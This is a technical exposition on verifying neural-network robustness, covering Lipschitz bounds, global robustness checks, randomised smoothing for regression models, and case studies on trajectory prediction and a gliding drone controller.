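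In the experiments, raising the relaxed threshold generally produced more proofs and fewer violations, as expected. It made no difference on the road signs, where α,β-CROWN found violations in 42 of 45 problems at every threshold, up to 98%, and timed out on the other three. Ignoring low-confidence mistakes doesn't help when a network gives wrong answers with very high confidence.

Levy and Katz don't try to prove their property. Their method, RoMA, estimates how likely a random input change is to produce a distinctly adversarial input:

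1. Sample a few hundred or more inputs from the ball.
2. For each one, record the highest confidence in any label other than the seed's.
3. Test whether these values follow a normal distribution. If they don't, apply a standard transformation (Box–Cox) and test again.
4. Use the fitted distribution to estimate how often the value would exceed the threshold. If the values still aren't normal, report failure.

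For one CIFAR-10 image with changes of up to 0.04, the recorded values averaged 49.9%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. RoMA estimated that about 4% of random changes would give a wrong label at least 60% confidence. The transformation is needed for most images, since fewer than 13% of the 10,000 test images had normally distributed values without it.

RoMA needs no access to the network's weights, and it avoids the looseness of the linear replacements by using the real softmax outputs. But its estimates depend on the fitted curve being accurate in the tail, where there are few or no samples.

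## How does the property relate to Lipschitz bounds and to global robustness?

(δ, ε)-local robustness allows an output to change by almost ε even when the input barely changes. A Lipschitz bound is stricter because it limits the output change in proportion to the input change. A Lipschitz bound that holds for every pair of nearby inputs can also be used to prove global robustness.

### Lipschitz robustness and the local Lipschitz constant

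Casadio and colleagues define Lipschitz robustness around a seed input. In the letters used here, a network has it for radius δ and constant L if

for every x: ‖x − x0‖ ≤ δ ⇒ ‖N(x) − N(x0)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x0‖.

Local robustness compares each input only with the seed, the input at the center of the ball. The local Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which the distance between outputs is at most L times the distance between inputs, for every pair of points in the ball. It therefore can't be smaller than the constant needed for pairs that include the seed.

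In the worked network from the earlier sections, y1 = 2 + h1 − 4·h2, y2 = 1 + 0.5·h1 and the seed is 0. For δ = 1, neither output differs from its seed value by more than x differs from the seed, so Lipschitz robustness holds with L = 1. No smaller L works, because y1 changes by exactly as much as x between x = 0 and x = 0.5. Between x = 0.5 and x = 1, however, y1 falls by 1.5 over a distance of 0.5, so the local Lipschitz constant is 3.

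Either constant limits the worst-case deviation. For any x in the ball and any output i,

|Nᵢ(x) − Nᵢ(x0)| ≤ L · ‖x − x0‖ ≤ L · δ.

So ω(δ) ≤ L·δ, and the network is (δ, ε)-locally robust for every ε above L·δ. With δ = 1, the constant at the seed gives a bound of 1, which equals the true deviation. The local Lipschitz constant gives a bound of 3, because it allows for y1 falling at its steepest rate all the way from the seed.

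Even the Lipschitz constant at the seed can overestimate the output deviation at other radii. With L = 1, the bound at δ = 5/6 is about 0.83, but the true deviation is 0.5.

A bound at the seed only loosely limits how much the outputs at other points can differ from each other. Wurm gives an extreme example, a function that equals x when x is rational and 0 when x is irrational. Its value at x differs from its value at 0 by at most |x|, so the bound holds at 0 with L = 1, but the function is discontinuous at every other point.

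### Can a network meet the deviation bound but no Lipschitz bound?

Casadio and colleagues write that some models meet the deviation bound but are not Lipschitz robust for any L, because whatever L is chosen, some input close enough to the seed violates the Lipschitz inequality.

For functions in general, local robustness at a seed doesn't imply a Lipschitz bound around it. The square root of |x| changes by at most 0.1 within 0.01 of the seed 0, so it is locally robust there for δ = 0.01 and any ε above 0.1. But the ratio of output change to input change, measured from the seed, is 100 at x = 0.0001 and grows without limit as x approaches 0.

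Every ReLU network has a finite Lipschitz constant. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive states, and within each one the outputs are linear functions of the input with a finite slope. The largest of these slopes is a Lipschitz constant for the whole network, because the output change between two points is the sum of the changes over the linear pieces of the straight line connecting them. The bound holds however close the two points are, since the output change shrinks with the distance.

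The order of choice matters, though. If someone fixes L first, we can always build a network that passes the deviation check and fails the Lipschitz check. Take

y = ReLU(k·x) − ReLU(k·x − 0.05),

which climbs from 0 to 0.05 with slope k and then stays there. With seed 0 and ε = 0.1, it passes for every δ. It fails Lipschitz robustness for any L below k, and k can be as large as we like.

The networks in Casadio and colleagues' experiments use ReLUs and limit the scores to a fixed range, so each has a finite Lipschitz constant. None met the Lipschitz condition at any test image, even though one passed the output check at every image. All of them would have met the condition at every image if the L tested had been large enough.

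Checking a given L is no easier in the worst case than checking a given ε. Wurm shows that Lipschitz robustness for ReLU networks and the L∞ norm is also co-NP-complete. The case L = 0 suggests why, because it means the outputs are constant throughout the ball, which is the same condition as ε = 0.

### Computing a bound from the layers

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers gives a Lipschitz constant for the whole network with little computation. For example, if one layer can at most double a change and the next can at most triple it, the two together can multiply it by at most six. A ReLU never enlarges a change, so its constant is 1.

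For the L∞ norm, a linear layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest sum of absolute weights feeding any one unit. In the worked network, the first layer has constant 1 and the second has |1| + |−4| = 5, so their product is 5. The network's true constant is 3, because the effects of h1 and h2 on y1 partly cancel when both ReLUs are active.

Most Lipschitz-based certification uses the Euclidean norm, for which the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. A Euclidean guarantee covers much smaller L∞ changes, since changing all n inputs by δ is a Euclidean change of δ·√n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so a Euclidean ball of radius 36/255 contains an L∞ ball of radius only about 0.65/255.

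### Certifying labels through the margin

If a network has Lipschitz constant L and margin m at an input, the half-margin theorem guarantees that the label stays the same for every input change smaller than m/(2L). *Lipschitz Thinking*, an October 2026 review of the field, gives a larger radius, m/(√2·L), for Euclidean norms.

The margin in the worked network is 1, which gives:

| Constant used | L | Limit on ω(1) | Certified label radius |
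|---|---|---|---|
| Distances from the seed only, δ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Every pair of points | 3 | 3 | 0.167 |
| Product of the layers | 5 | 5 | 0.1 |
| True value | – | 1 | 0.857 |

Separate Lipschitz constants for each output give a larger certified radius. The steepest slopes of y1 and y2 are 3 and 0.5, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 3.5 per unit of input change, and the certified radius is 1/3.5, or about 0.286.

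A global Lipschitz constant holds over the whole input space, so it needs computing only once. After that, a single run of the network gives the margin, and hence the radius, for any new input. But ordinary training gives constants too large to be useful. Leino and colleagues reported an upper bound of about ten million for a standard CIFAR-10 classifier. When they trained the network with the bound built into its "no label" output, the bound fell to 15.8. An optimisation search showed that the retrained network's true global constant was at least 11.0.

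Certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set then took 0.4 seconds, compared with about 42 minutes for an earlier method based on linear relaxation. Randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of each input and gives only a probabilistic guarantee, took over ten hours. At a Euclidean radius of 36/255, 58% of the test images were both correctly classified and certified, compared with 51% for the best earlier deterministic method. But accuracy on unaltered images was lower, at 77% compared with 86% for a standard network.

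Leino and colleagues prove that if local Lipschitz constants certify a classifier at a finite set of points, there is another classifier that gives those points the same labels and whose global constant certifies them all. A global constant therefore need not certify fewer points, even though local constants are usually smaller. In their construction, the score grows with distance from the decision boundary at the same rate everywhere. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a classifier.

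### The present state of Lipschitz networks

Most designs now fix the Lipschitz constant in advance. They compute each layer's weight matrix from freely adjustable parameters, using a formula that ensures the matrix never lengthens a vector, such as division by the spectral norm. A chain of such layers has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. If input and output changes are measured in the Euclidean norm, the network is (δ, ε)-locally robust at every seed whenever ε is greater than δ, and no verifier is needed.

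*Lipschitz Thinking* compares a Lipschitz network with an ordinary one, ResNet-56, on a CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network has a margin of 10.2, but it falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The Lipschitz network's margin shrinks slowly, and its certified radius is about 0.24.

The approach now extends to models with a billion parameters, but transformers remain a problem. Their attention layers multiply the input by weights that depend on the input, so their slope grows without limit as the inputs grow. Designers have built substitute attention layers with a finite Lipschitz constant, but according to the review, no transformer has yet been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older type of image classifier.

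Certificates can also be false. The usual way to compute a spectral norm is the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose. Its estimate approaches the true value from below, so if it stops early, L is too small and every certified radius is too large. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) presents a certifier written in Dafny, a language that lets a computer check a program against its specification. It also reports exploitable errors in Leino and colleagues' reference code. In one demonstration, that code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks produced adversarial examples within that radius.

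Rounding errors can produce false certificates in Lipschitz-based checks, as they can in other verifiers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) presents the first Lipschitz-based check whose guarantee covers the network's rounded calculations.

### Global robustness with two copies of the network

(δ, ε)-global robustness lets both inputs vary. For any x and x′ in a region that are within δ of each other, every output must differ by less than ε. Katz and colleagues set this property aside in 2017 as too hard to check.

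A Lipschitz constant L for the region proves this for every ε above L·δ. The larger constant applies here. In the worked network, two inputs 0.1 apart can have y1 values that differ by 0.3, whereas the worst-case deviation at the seed for δ = 0.1 is 0.1.

In Katz and colleagues' two-copy check, one copy of the network receives x and the other receives x′, and linear constraints keep each coordinate of x′ within δ of the same coordinate of x. The verifier searches for a pair at which some output differs by ε or more. Swapping x and x′ turns an increase in an output into a decrease, so the verifier needs only m searches for a network with m outputs, half as many as the local check.

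Each search is much larger, though. For the worked network over the region from −1 to 1, each of the two ReLUs could be active or inactive in each of the two copies, which gives 16 combinations, compared with two for the local check at seed 0 with δ = 0.4.

Katz and colleagues suggest dividing the region into parts and testing each on a separate machine. If the parts only touch, this misses pairs of inputs on opposite sides of a dividing line, a problem that *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* notes for its own method. To cover these pairs, neighbouring parts must overlap by at least δ.

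Local proofs can also be combined into a global one. Suppose every point in the region is within r of some seed, and the network is (δ + r, ε/2)-locally robust at every seed. For any x and x′ within δ of each other, the seed nearest to x is within δ + r of both. The outputs at x and x′ are then each within ε/2 of the seed's outputs, so they differ by less than ε. The earlier example with five inputs would need 100,000 seeds for r = 0.05. The number of seeds grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this method is infeasible for images.

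### Labels cannot be robust everywhere

Label robustness fails somewhere in almost any network that uses more than one label, as noted earlier. Wurm describes an exception, in which the scores are exactly tied along a strip between two regions with different labels, so that both labels are acceptable there. His example has one input and two outputs:

- f1 is 0 up to x = −1, rises to ½ at x = −½, stays at ½ until x = ½, rises to 1 at x = 1 and stays there.
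- f2 = 1 − f1.

The scores tie between −½ and ½. If a tie counts as either label, this function is label-robust at every seed for radii up to ½. (Wurm gives the radius as 1, but the ball of radius 1 around 0 contains both −1 and 1, where the labels differ and the scores don't tie.) Wurm considers such flat ties unlikely in an ordinarily trained network.

The output version does not have this problem. A network with outputs x and −x changes label at 0, but neither output changes by more than the input does. The network is therefore (δ, ε)-globally robust over all real numbers whenever ε is greater than δ.

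*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) objects that methods of this kind find the largest output change but can't determine whether the classification changes. The global bound alone can't, but with the half-margin theorem it guarantees that the label stays the same throughout the ball around an input, if the input has a large enough margin and the ball lies inside the region.

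### Requiring robustness only at high confidence

Another way around the boundary problem is to exempt inputs on which the network has low confidence. Athavale and colleagues require that if the network's confidence at x is above a threshold, every input within δ of x gets the same label as x. Confidence is normally low near a boundary, so inputs there don't count as violations.

They check this with two copies of the network in Marabou, approximating the softmax with 35 straight segments. Their four networks had up to 50 units and predicted outcomes such as credit risk and income. On the German credit data, Marabou found violations at thresholds below 70% and proved the property above 75%, even for large input changes. The other three networks passed at thresholds above 50%, with proofs taking 50 seconds or less. These passes should be interpreted carefully, because a network also passes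 if its confidence never exceeds the threshold or if it gives every input the same label.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* relaxes the requirement further by counting a violation only if the network's confidence exceeds the threshold on both inputs. Like relaxed robustness, this ignores label changes made with low confidence, which a system could reject anyway.

A global limit on confidence changes would imply both versions. With a threshold of 90%, the original version holds if every confidence changes by less than 40 points, because the first label then stays above 50%. The relaxed version needs only a limit of 80 points, because another label can exceed 90% only if the first falls from above 90% to below 10%.

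### How far global verification has come

Later methods gain most of their precision by tracking the difference between the two copies directly. In the example network, over the region from −1 to 1, interval arithmetic bounds y1 between 0 and 3 in each copy, so subtracting the ranges gives a bound of 3 on the difference, however small δ is. If we instead track the difference through the layers, h1 and h2 can each differ by at most δ, so y1 can differ by at most 5δ. For δ = 0.1, this bound is 0.5, and the true maximum is 0.3.

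*Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022) links the two copies layer by layer in this way and computes an upper bound on the smallest ε for a given δ. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* tracks one zonotope for each copy and a third for their difference. When the result is too imprecise, its tool, TwoSafe, splits the zonotopes, leaving enough overlap to keep every pair.

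The table shows the lowest confidence threshold that TwoSafe proved for input changes of up to 0.001, with the time taken. Each check had a two-hour limit.

| Network | ReLUs | Inputs | Threshold on one input | Threshold on both inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school outcomes | 7 | 4 | 60% (1.3 s) | 60% (2.0 s) |
| Particle classifier at CERN | 80 | 16 | 90% (0.7 s) | 80% (58 s) |
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 5 | 70% (6,742 s) | 60% (6,914 s) |
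| Human activity recognition | 500 | 561 | 60% (1.4 s) | 60% (11 s) |

Athavale and colleagues' earlier tool verified only the law school network. On the others, it ran out of time or memory, or reported violations that were not real.

The number of ReLUs is a poor predictor of verification time here. The activity network is the largest but among the quickest to verify, probably because its training favoured small weights. The ACAS Xu network took nearly two hours, even though the test covered only part of its input space. The input changes are very small. With changes of 0.01, TwoSafe could prove the one-input version for the activity network only at a threshold of 99%, and it found a real violation of the two-input version at 60%.

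These checks concern labels. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the two-number form of global robustness, with ε as the input radius and δ as the second number, and applies the splitting methods that local verifiers already use.

### Robustness for random pairs

*Robustness of Neural Networks* uses a Lipschitz condition that may fail for a small fraction of input pairs, so it doesn't require a proof about every pair. Pairs are drawn from the distribution of inputs that the network will receive in use, and only those within δ of each other count. For these pairs, the output change must be at most k times the input change with a probability of at least, say, 99.9%.

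The proposed algorithm builds two copies of the network and works backwards from the violation to find a set of regions that contains every violating pair. The regions also contain non-violating pairs, so the algorithm samples inside them to estimate the probability of a violation. This lets it measure rare failures without drawing millions of ordinary pairs.

The paper presents no experiments, and its method needs a description of the input distribution, which is rarely available for images. Two independently drawn photographs will almost never be within a small δ of each other, so nearly all sampled pairs would be unusable. The condition is more practical for a controller with five inputs, but it still gives no protection against an attacker, who can deliberately choose a rare pair that violates it.

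## How is the property used when a network predicts numbers and has no labels?

Many networks perform regression, meaning they output a quantity, such as an angle, a distance or a steering command, instead of scores for labels. (δ, ε)-local robustness applies to these networks unchanged.

### Why a label check doesn't fit

Label robustness requires N(x) = N(x0) for every x in the ball. If N(x) is a real number, this means the output can't change, so almost any network whose output depends on its input fails, however small the ball is.

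Dividing the outputs into bins would create labels, but the bin edges would be arbitrary, whereas a classifier's boundary separates two different answers. With bins 10° wide, a change from 9.9° to 10.1° would change the label and fail the check, while a much larger change from 0.1° to 9.9° would pass.

Bins make more sense when a later decision depends on a threshold, for example when a car brakes if its estimated distance to an obstacle falls below 5 metres. Reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, are a similar case. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats reward modelling as a two-label problem based on the margin between rewards. This works when only the ranking of two answers matters, but it ignores how far each reward moves.

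We could also give each seed its own bin, centred on the network's output at that seed. If the two labels are "within ε of the seed's output" and "not within ε", checking that the label stays the same is equivalent to checking that the output stays within ε. Wurm's conversion, described earlier, does this for several outputs at once.

Without labels there is no margin to compare ε with, so users choose ε in the output's own unit. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models* (Miri Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that works out a camera's position from its picture. In a scene of 100 by 100 metres, a user might accept a deviation of half a metre. Angles need extra care because they wrap around, so 175° and −175° are 10° apart, not 350°.

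### Averaging over noise

The verifiers described earlier can check regression networks exactly, but they scale poorly to large networks whose inputs can all vary. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by replacing the network with an average of its outputs. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved a tight guarantee for the version used with classifiers, which takes a majority vote. A majority vote doesn't work for numerical outputs, so regression needs a different rule.

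The simplest rule is to take the mean. Let f be the original network, with one output, and let e be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn separately for every input value. The smoothed predictor is

g(x) = the average of f(x + e) over all possible noise e.

Nobody can compute this average exactly for a large network, so we draw thousands of noise samples, run the network on each noisy input and average the results.

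Averaging the network's outputs over noisy copies of the seed input limits how fast the prediction can change. If the seed moves slightly, most of the new noisy copies could also have come from the old seed, so the two averages use much the same outputs.

### α-smoothing

*RS-Reg* (Miri Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2024) defines a probabilistic version of the property for regression. The user sets an accepted range for each output and a probability P. The property holds if, at every input in the ball, each output falls within its range with probability at least P.

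Suppose a fraction p of the network's noisy outputs at the seed fall within the accepted range. Their result for the original network with noise added, before any averaging, guarantees the property for Euclidean input changes of up to

σ · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(P)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.95 and P = 0.8, the radius is about 0.40. With P = 0.99 it is negative, because too many outputs fall outside the range even before anyone changes the input.

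Averaging several noisy outputs doesn't necessarily help, because a single extreme output can move the mean out of the accepted range. *RS-Reg* therefore assumes that the outputs are bounded when it certifies the mean. α-smoothing removes this assumption by sorting the outputs, discarding a fraction α from each end and averaging the rest. For example, with 50 samples and α = 0.2, it discards the ten highest and the ten lowest outputs. If no more than ten outputs are outside the accepted range, the trimmed mean must be inside it. When each output has a 90% chance of being inside, there is about a 99% chance that no more than ten are outside. A 90% success rate for the noisy outputs is therefore enough to reach P = 0.99, and the radius in the example rises from negative to about 0.18.

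Miri Rekavandi and colleagues tested α-smoothing on a camera-location system at three sites in Cambridge, with tolerances of 1 or 5 metres. Most images had a positive certified radius. Images with little or no certified robustness tended to have poor lighting, an awkward viewpoint or something blocking the view.

They also prove that for P = 50%, the radius for the unsmoothed network is the same as for a smoothed classifier with the labels "inside the range" and "outside the range". The method therefore counts how many outputs are acceptable but ignores how far each one is from the seed's output.

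### How far the average can move

*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) uses that missing information to guarantee that the smoothed prediction stays within ε of its value at the seed. This is (δ, ε)-local robustness for g in the Euclidean norm.

Their simplest bound needs only the variance C of the noisy outputs at the seed. To see where it comes from, suppose the seed moves by a distance r. Each noisy input now has a different probability density, and we can write w for the new density divided by the old one. The average at the new point equals the old average with each output weighted by w, so

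g(new) − g(old) = the average of (f − g(old)) · (w − 1), over noise around the old point.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares. The average square of f − g(old) is C, and for Gaussian noise the average square of w − 1 is e^(r²/σ²) − 1. The smoothed prediction therefore moves by at most

√(C · (e^(r²/σ²) − 1)).

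Setting this equal to ε and solving for r gives the certified radius:

R = σ · √(ln(1 + ε²/C)).

With σ = 0.5, C = 0.04 and ε = 0.2, ε²/C is 1 and the radius R is 0.5 · √(ln 2) ≈ 0.416. Doubling the tolerance ε to 0.4 raises R only to 0.634. Halving the variance C to 0.02 instead, with ε still at 0.2, raises R to 0.524. Adding noise increases σ, which raises R if C stays the same, but it often increases C too and can make the prediction less accurate.

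Zhang and Frank derive the same formula by searching for the worst possible function with variance C. Such a function exists, and its output changes by the full amount the formula allows, so C alone can't guarantee a larger radius.

### Adding the gradient

The worst function for a given variance may be much steeper or flatter at the seed than the real smoothed predictor. Measuring the steepness rules out many bad cases. Let G be the length of g's gradient at the seed, which is its steepest slope there. The bound becomes

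√(C − σ²G²) · √(e^(r²/σ²) − 1 − r²/σ²) + r·G.

The last term is how far g would move if its slope stayed at G. A straight line with that slope accounts for σ²G² of the variance, so only the remainder can come from curvature. No simple formula gives R from this bound, but the bound always grows with r, so we can find R by bisection.

For the same σ, C and ε, the radius depends on G as follows:

| Gradient norm G | Certified radius |
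|---|---|
| not measured | 0.416 |
| 0 | 0.535 |
| 0.2 | 0.444 |
| 0.33 | 0.416 |
| 0.4 | 0.500 |

A gradient norm of 0.33 is the worst case, and measuring it adds no information. G can't exceed 0.4 here, because a straight line with that slope accounts for all the variance. For that line the bound is exact, because the output moves by 0.2 over a distance of 0.5.

The method estimates everything by running the network on noisy inputs. It doesn't need the network's weights or derivatives, because the gradient of g equals the average of f(x + e)·e/σ². Zhang and Frank calculate confidence intervals for the variance and the gradient norm. They use the upper end of the variance interval and whichever value in the gradient norm interval gives the smallest radius.

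When the outputs have known limits, such as 0 to 116 years for an age, adding the mean and those limits as further constraints gives the tightest version. This version is solved numerically and used in the main experiments.

### Results on digits and faces

The first task was to predict the rotation angle of a handwritten digit. The network had about 50,000 parameters and an average error of 4.53° on test images. Zhang and Frank certified 100 images with a tolerance of 10° and 10,000 noise samples per image. In the second task, a pretrained network estimated people's ages from photographs, and Zhang and Frank certified 100 faces with a tolerance of 6 years and 5,000 noise samples per face. For each method, they used whichever of five noise levels gave the largest average radius.

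| Method | Mean radius, digits (ε = 10°) | Mean radius, ages (ε = 6 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Variance, mean and output limits | 0.090 | 1.651 |
| The same plus the gradient | 0.210 | 2.152 |
| α-smoothing | 0.120 | 0.817 |

The radii are Euclidean, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The largest L∞ ball inside a Euclidean ball of radius 0.210 around a 784-pixel digit has a radius of only about 1.9/255. For the faces, which have 12,288 input values, a Euclidean radius of 2.152 corresponds to about 5/255.

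On the digits, the gradient method gave every image a positive radius, while α-smoothing failed on six. The gradient method's advantage depended on heavy noise. At the lowest noise level, α-smoothing had the larger average radius (0.120 against 0.078), but at the two highest levels it certified nothing. On the faces, α-smoothing failed on 59 of the 100 images, and the gradient method gave a larger radius on 76.

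The two methods' results aren't fully comparable. Zhang and Frank set both methods to 90%, but this is the chance of an acceptable output for α-smoothing and the confidence in the estimates of C and G for their own method. α-smoothing also measures deviations from the original network's output, while their method measures them from the smoothed output.

The gradient method still did better than α-smoothing on the digit images when predictions had to be accurate as well as robust. For 95% of the images, its prediction was within 10° of the true angle and had a certified radius of at least 0.15, compared with 39% for α-smoothing.

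The age results are harder to interpret because large radii are only useful if the predictions are still accurate. The original network's average error was 6.73 years, more than the tolerance, and heavier smoothing made the predictions less accurate. The largest radii came at the heaviest noise level, where the standard deviation was three-quarters of the range of pixel values.

Zhang and Frank also attacked the smoothed digit predictor to see how conservative the certificates were. On 82 images, the smallest successful attack they found was on average 3.4 times the certified radius. On the other 18, they found no successful attack within a distance of 5. A better attack might succeed at a smaller distance, so the true radii of those 82 images could average less than 3.4 times the certified ones.

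On two of the 82 images, the attack succeeded inside the certified radius, in one case at 0.39 times that radius. Zhang and Frank attribute this to sampling error, which a 95% confidence level allows for. Another possible cause is that the attack test averaged angles around the circle, while the certificate treats them as ordinary numbers.

### How this differs from a verifier's proof

A verifier proves the property for the original network, but a smoothing certificate covers only g, which can behave very differently. Take

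y = ReLU(1,000·x) − ReLU(1,000·x − 1),

which climbs from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 0.001. At seed 0 with ε = 0.1, the original fails for any δ of 0.0001 or more. With σ = 0.5, its smoothed version stays within 0.1 up to a distance of about 0.127. The variance bound certifies 0.099 of this, and adding the gradient raises it to 0.112. Anyone who deployed the original network on the strength of that certificate would be badly misled.

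Smoothing can also make an output less robust. In the example network from the earlier sections, y1 falls from 2 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, and its worst-case deviation for δ = 1 is 1. With σ = 0.5, the smoothed y1 falls from 2.03 to 0.84, a drop of 1.19, so the smoothed version fails with ε = 1.1 while the original passes.

The guarantee is also statistical. Unlike a verifier's proof, which can fail only through bugs or rounding errors, a smoothing certificate can also be wrong because the noise samples happen to be unrepresentative. α-smoothing can account for this with exact confidence intervals because it only counts acceptable outputs. Zhang and Frank estimate a variance and a gradient norm, and their intervals are asymptotic, reaching the stated confidence only as the number of samples grows without limit. They acknowledge that strict validity isn't guaranteed for any finite number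 of samples. In a test on one digit, the radius from 10,000 samples was within 5% of the value from a much larger sample.

The certificate covers the exact average, but a deployed system has to estimate that average from samples. With C = 0.04 and 10,000 samples, the typical error is √(0.04/10,000) = 0.002, or 1% of a tolerance of 0.2. With 100 samples it is 0.02, or 10%. The smoothed predictor therefore needs many runs of the network for each prediction, which might be too slow for a controller.

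Smoothing works on networks that a verifier can't handle, because it only needs to run the network. Zhang and Frank could therefore certify a pretrained face model without changing it or analysing its layers. A certificate for one digit took 5 to 10 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor. However, the radius that smoothing can certify while keeping predictions accurate shrinks as the number of input dimensions grows.

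### Smoothing vehicle predictions

Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues tested smoothing on networks that predict where a nearby vehicle will go next, as self-driving cars must (*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, 2026). They slightly altered the vehicle's recorded past movements and measured the average distance in metres between the predicted and true paths. The smoothed versions averaged 20 noisy predictions. The table gives their results for one predictor, Trajectron++, on German roundabouts, with a noise level of 0.25 metres.

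| Version | No attack | Attack up to 0.25 m | Attack up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 0.12 | 4.99 | 6.34 |
| Noise on positions, at prediction only | 0.34 | 1.41 | 2.71 |
| Noise on steering and acceleration, in training and prediction | 0.38 | 0.49 | 1.10 |

These figures measure error against the true path, but they also give a lower limit on how far the output moved. The true path is the same with and without the attack, so if the average error rises from 0.12 to 4.99 metres, the predicted positions moved by at least 4.87 metres on average. An input change of 0.25 metres therefore moved the output almost 20 times as far. For the version in the last row, the same reasoning gives a lower limit of only 0.11 metres, although the actual movement could be larger.

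Smoothing about tripled the prediction error when there was no attack, and it didn't always help against attacks. Adding 1 metre of noise to steering and acceleration only at prediction time led to an error of 10.6 metres under the smallest attack, twice that of the unsmoothed network. The experiments provide no certificates, so a stronger attack could still cause larger errors.

### A gliding drone

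Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, tried to verify a neural network meant to keep a drone close to a straight sloping path. The drone is a few centimetres wide and modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. It has no engine and steers by shifting its centre of mass. Every half second, the network receives six numbers (two speeds, the rotation rate, the pitch angle and two position coordinates) and outputs where the centre of mass should be. The network has only 11 ReLUs, in layers of 6, 4 and 1, and was trained to copy a conventional controller in nine simulated flights.

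Kessler and colleagues wanted to check Lipschitz robustness, which limits the output change in proportion to the input change. They used the verifier Marabou through the specification language Vehicle, and this set-up couldn't include the input distance in the condition. They therefore checked (δ, ε)-local robustness instead, using a fixed tolerance around each training point equal to a constant L divided by the input radius.

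Dividing by the radius makes the test easier as the ball shrinks. With L = 0.01 and a radius of 0.00001, the output may change by 1,000. Every test with a tolerance of 1 or more passed at all points, which means little if the output is on a scale from 0 to 1, as the inputs are. The other results, converted to the letters used here, were:

| δ | ε | Passed, ordinary training | Passed, adversarial training |
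|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 96.1% | 99.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | timed out | 92.5% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 17.0% | 23.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | timed out | 13.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | timed out | 0% |

The adversarially trained network, whose training penalised steep slopes near the training points, did slightly better. But many of the failures may be unrelated to robustness. The printed specification compares the network's output near each training point with the output recorded in the training data, not with the network's own output at that point. A network that had copied the conventional controller imperfectly would fail even if its output stayed constant around each point. This would explain why the pass rate depends mostly on ε and hardly on δ. For an output to change by more than 0.1 within a radius of 0.0001, its slope would have to exceed 1,000, which is unlikely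 in such a small network.

The first two rows are also inconsistent for the ordinary network. Any point that passes at δ = 0.001 must also pass at δ = 0.0001 with the same tolerance, yet the pass rate is higher at the larger radius. The percentages probably cover different numbers of points, since some runs timed out partway.

An 11-ReLU network has at most 2,048 combinations of ReLU states, so the timeouts were probably due more to the tools than to the difficulty of the problem. Marabou couldn't evaluate the network at two inputs in one query, so Kessler and colleagues joined two copies into a single larger network. They could have avoided this by running the network once at each training point and entering its output as a constant, as Katz and colleagues did in 2017.

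Even a perfect result would show only that similar states receive similar commands, not that the drone follows its path. Kessler and colleagues tested path-following separately, with rules such as one requiring the network to pitch the drone down whenever it was more than a certain distance above the path. They could prove that the network obeyed this rule only for distances of at least 46 for the ordinary network and 30 for the adversarially trained one. Horizontal positions in the data reached only about 42, so they considered these guarantees too weak to be useful.

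They also used CORA, a tool that combines the controller with the equations of flight and computes a region containing every position the drone could reach. The drone had to be within 2 units of the path after 20 seconds. CORA confirmed this for the adversarially trained network but not for the ordinary one. The result covers a range of starting heights with the other five starting values fixed, because varying more of them made the computed region grow uncontrollably. Some of these calculations took over eight hours.

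## How are δ and ε chosen, and can a network be trained to meet them?

Testing (δ, ε)-local robustness requires choosing seed inputs, an input radius δ and an output tolerance ε. Katz and colleagues left all three choices open in 2017. They hoped the choices would eventually be automated, probably using the distribution of the network's training data.

### Choosing the seed inputs

Most evaluations check robustness around test images. *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial for Vehicle, the specification language used in the drone project, suggests checking label robustness around 500 images and reporting the percentage proved robust. If the images are a random sample and 90% pass, the pass rate for similar images is probably within about three percentage points of 90%. We can't tell from that figure whether a particular new image would pass.

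Katz and colleagues also suggest finding regions where the outputs change steeply and testing those first, because violations are most likely there. This saves time when a single violation is enough to reject the network. But the pass rate on seeds from these regions would be lower than on ordinary inputs, so a tester who wants to estimate the ordinary pass rate and also search for faults needs two sets of seeds.

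### Choosing the input radius

The radius should cover input changes that are expected in use and should have little effect on the output. For a physical input, sensor accuracy is a natural guide. If a distance sensor can be wrong by 5 metres, the radius for that input should be at least 5 metres. Sensors differ in accuracy, so each input needs its own radius or must be scaled so that its typical error equals one unit.

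The allowed input change can also be a percentage of the input's value. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, uses 5% in an example about surrogate models, which are networks that replace slower calculations. A percentage is convenient, but it allows no change to an input of zero, and the change it allows to other inputs depends on where the scale has its zero. For example, 5% of 1 °C is 0.05 degrees, but 5% of the same temperature in kelvin (274 K) is 13.7 degrees.

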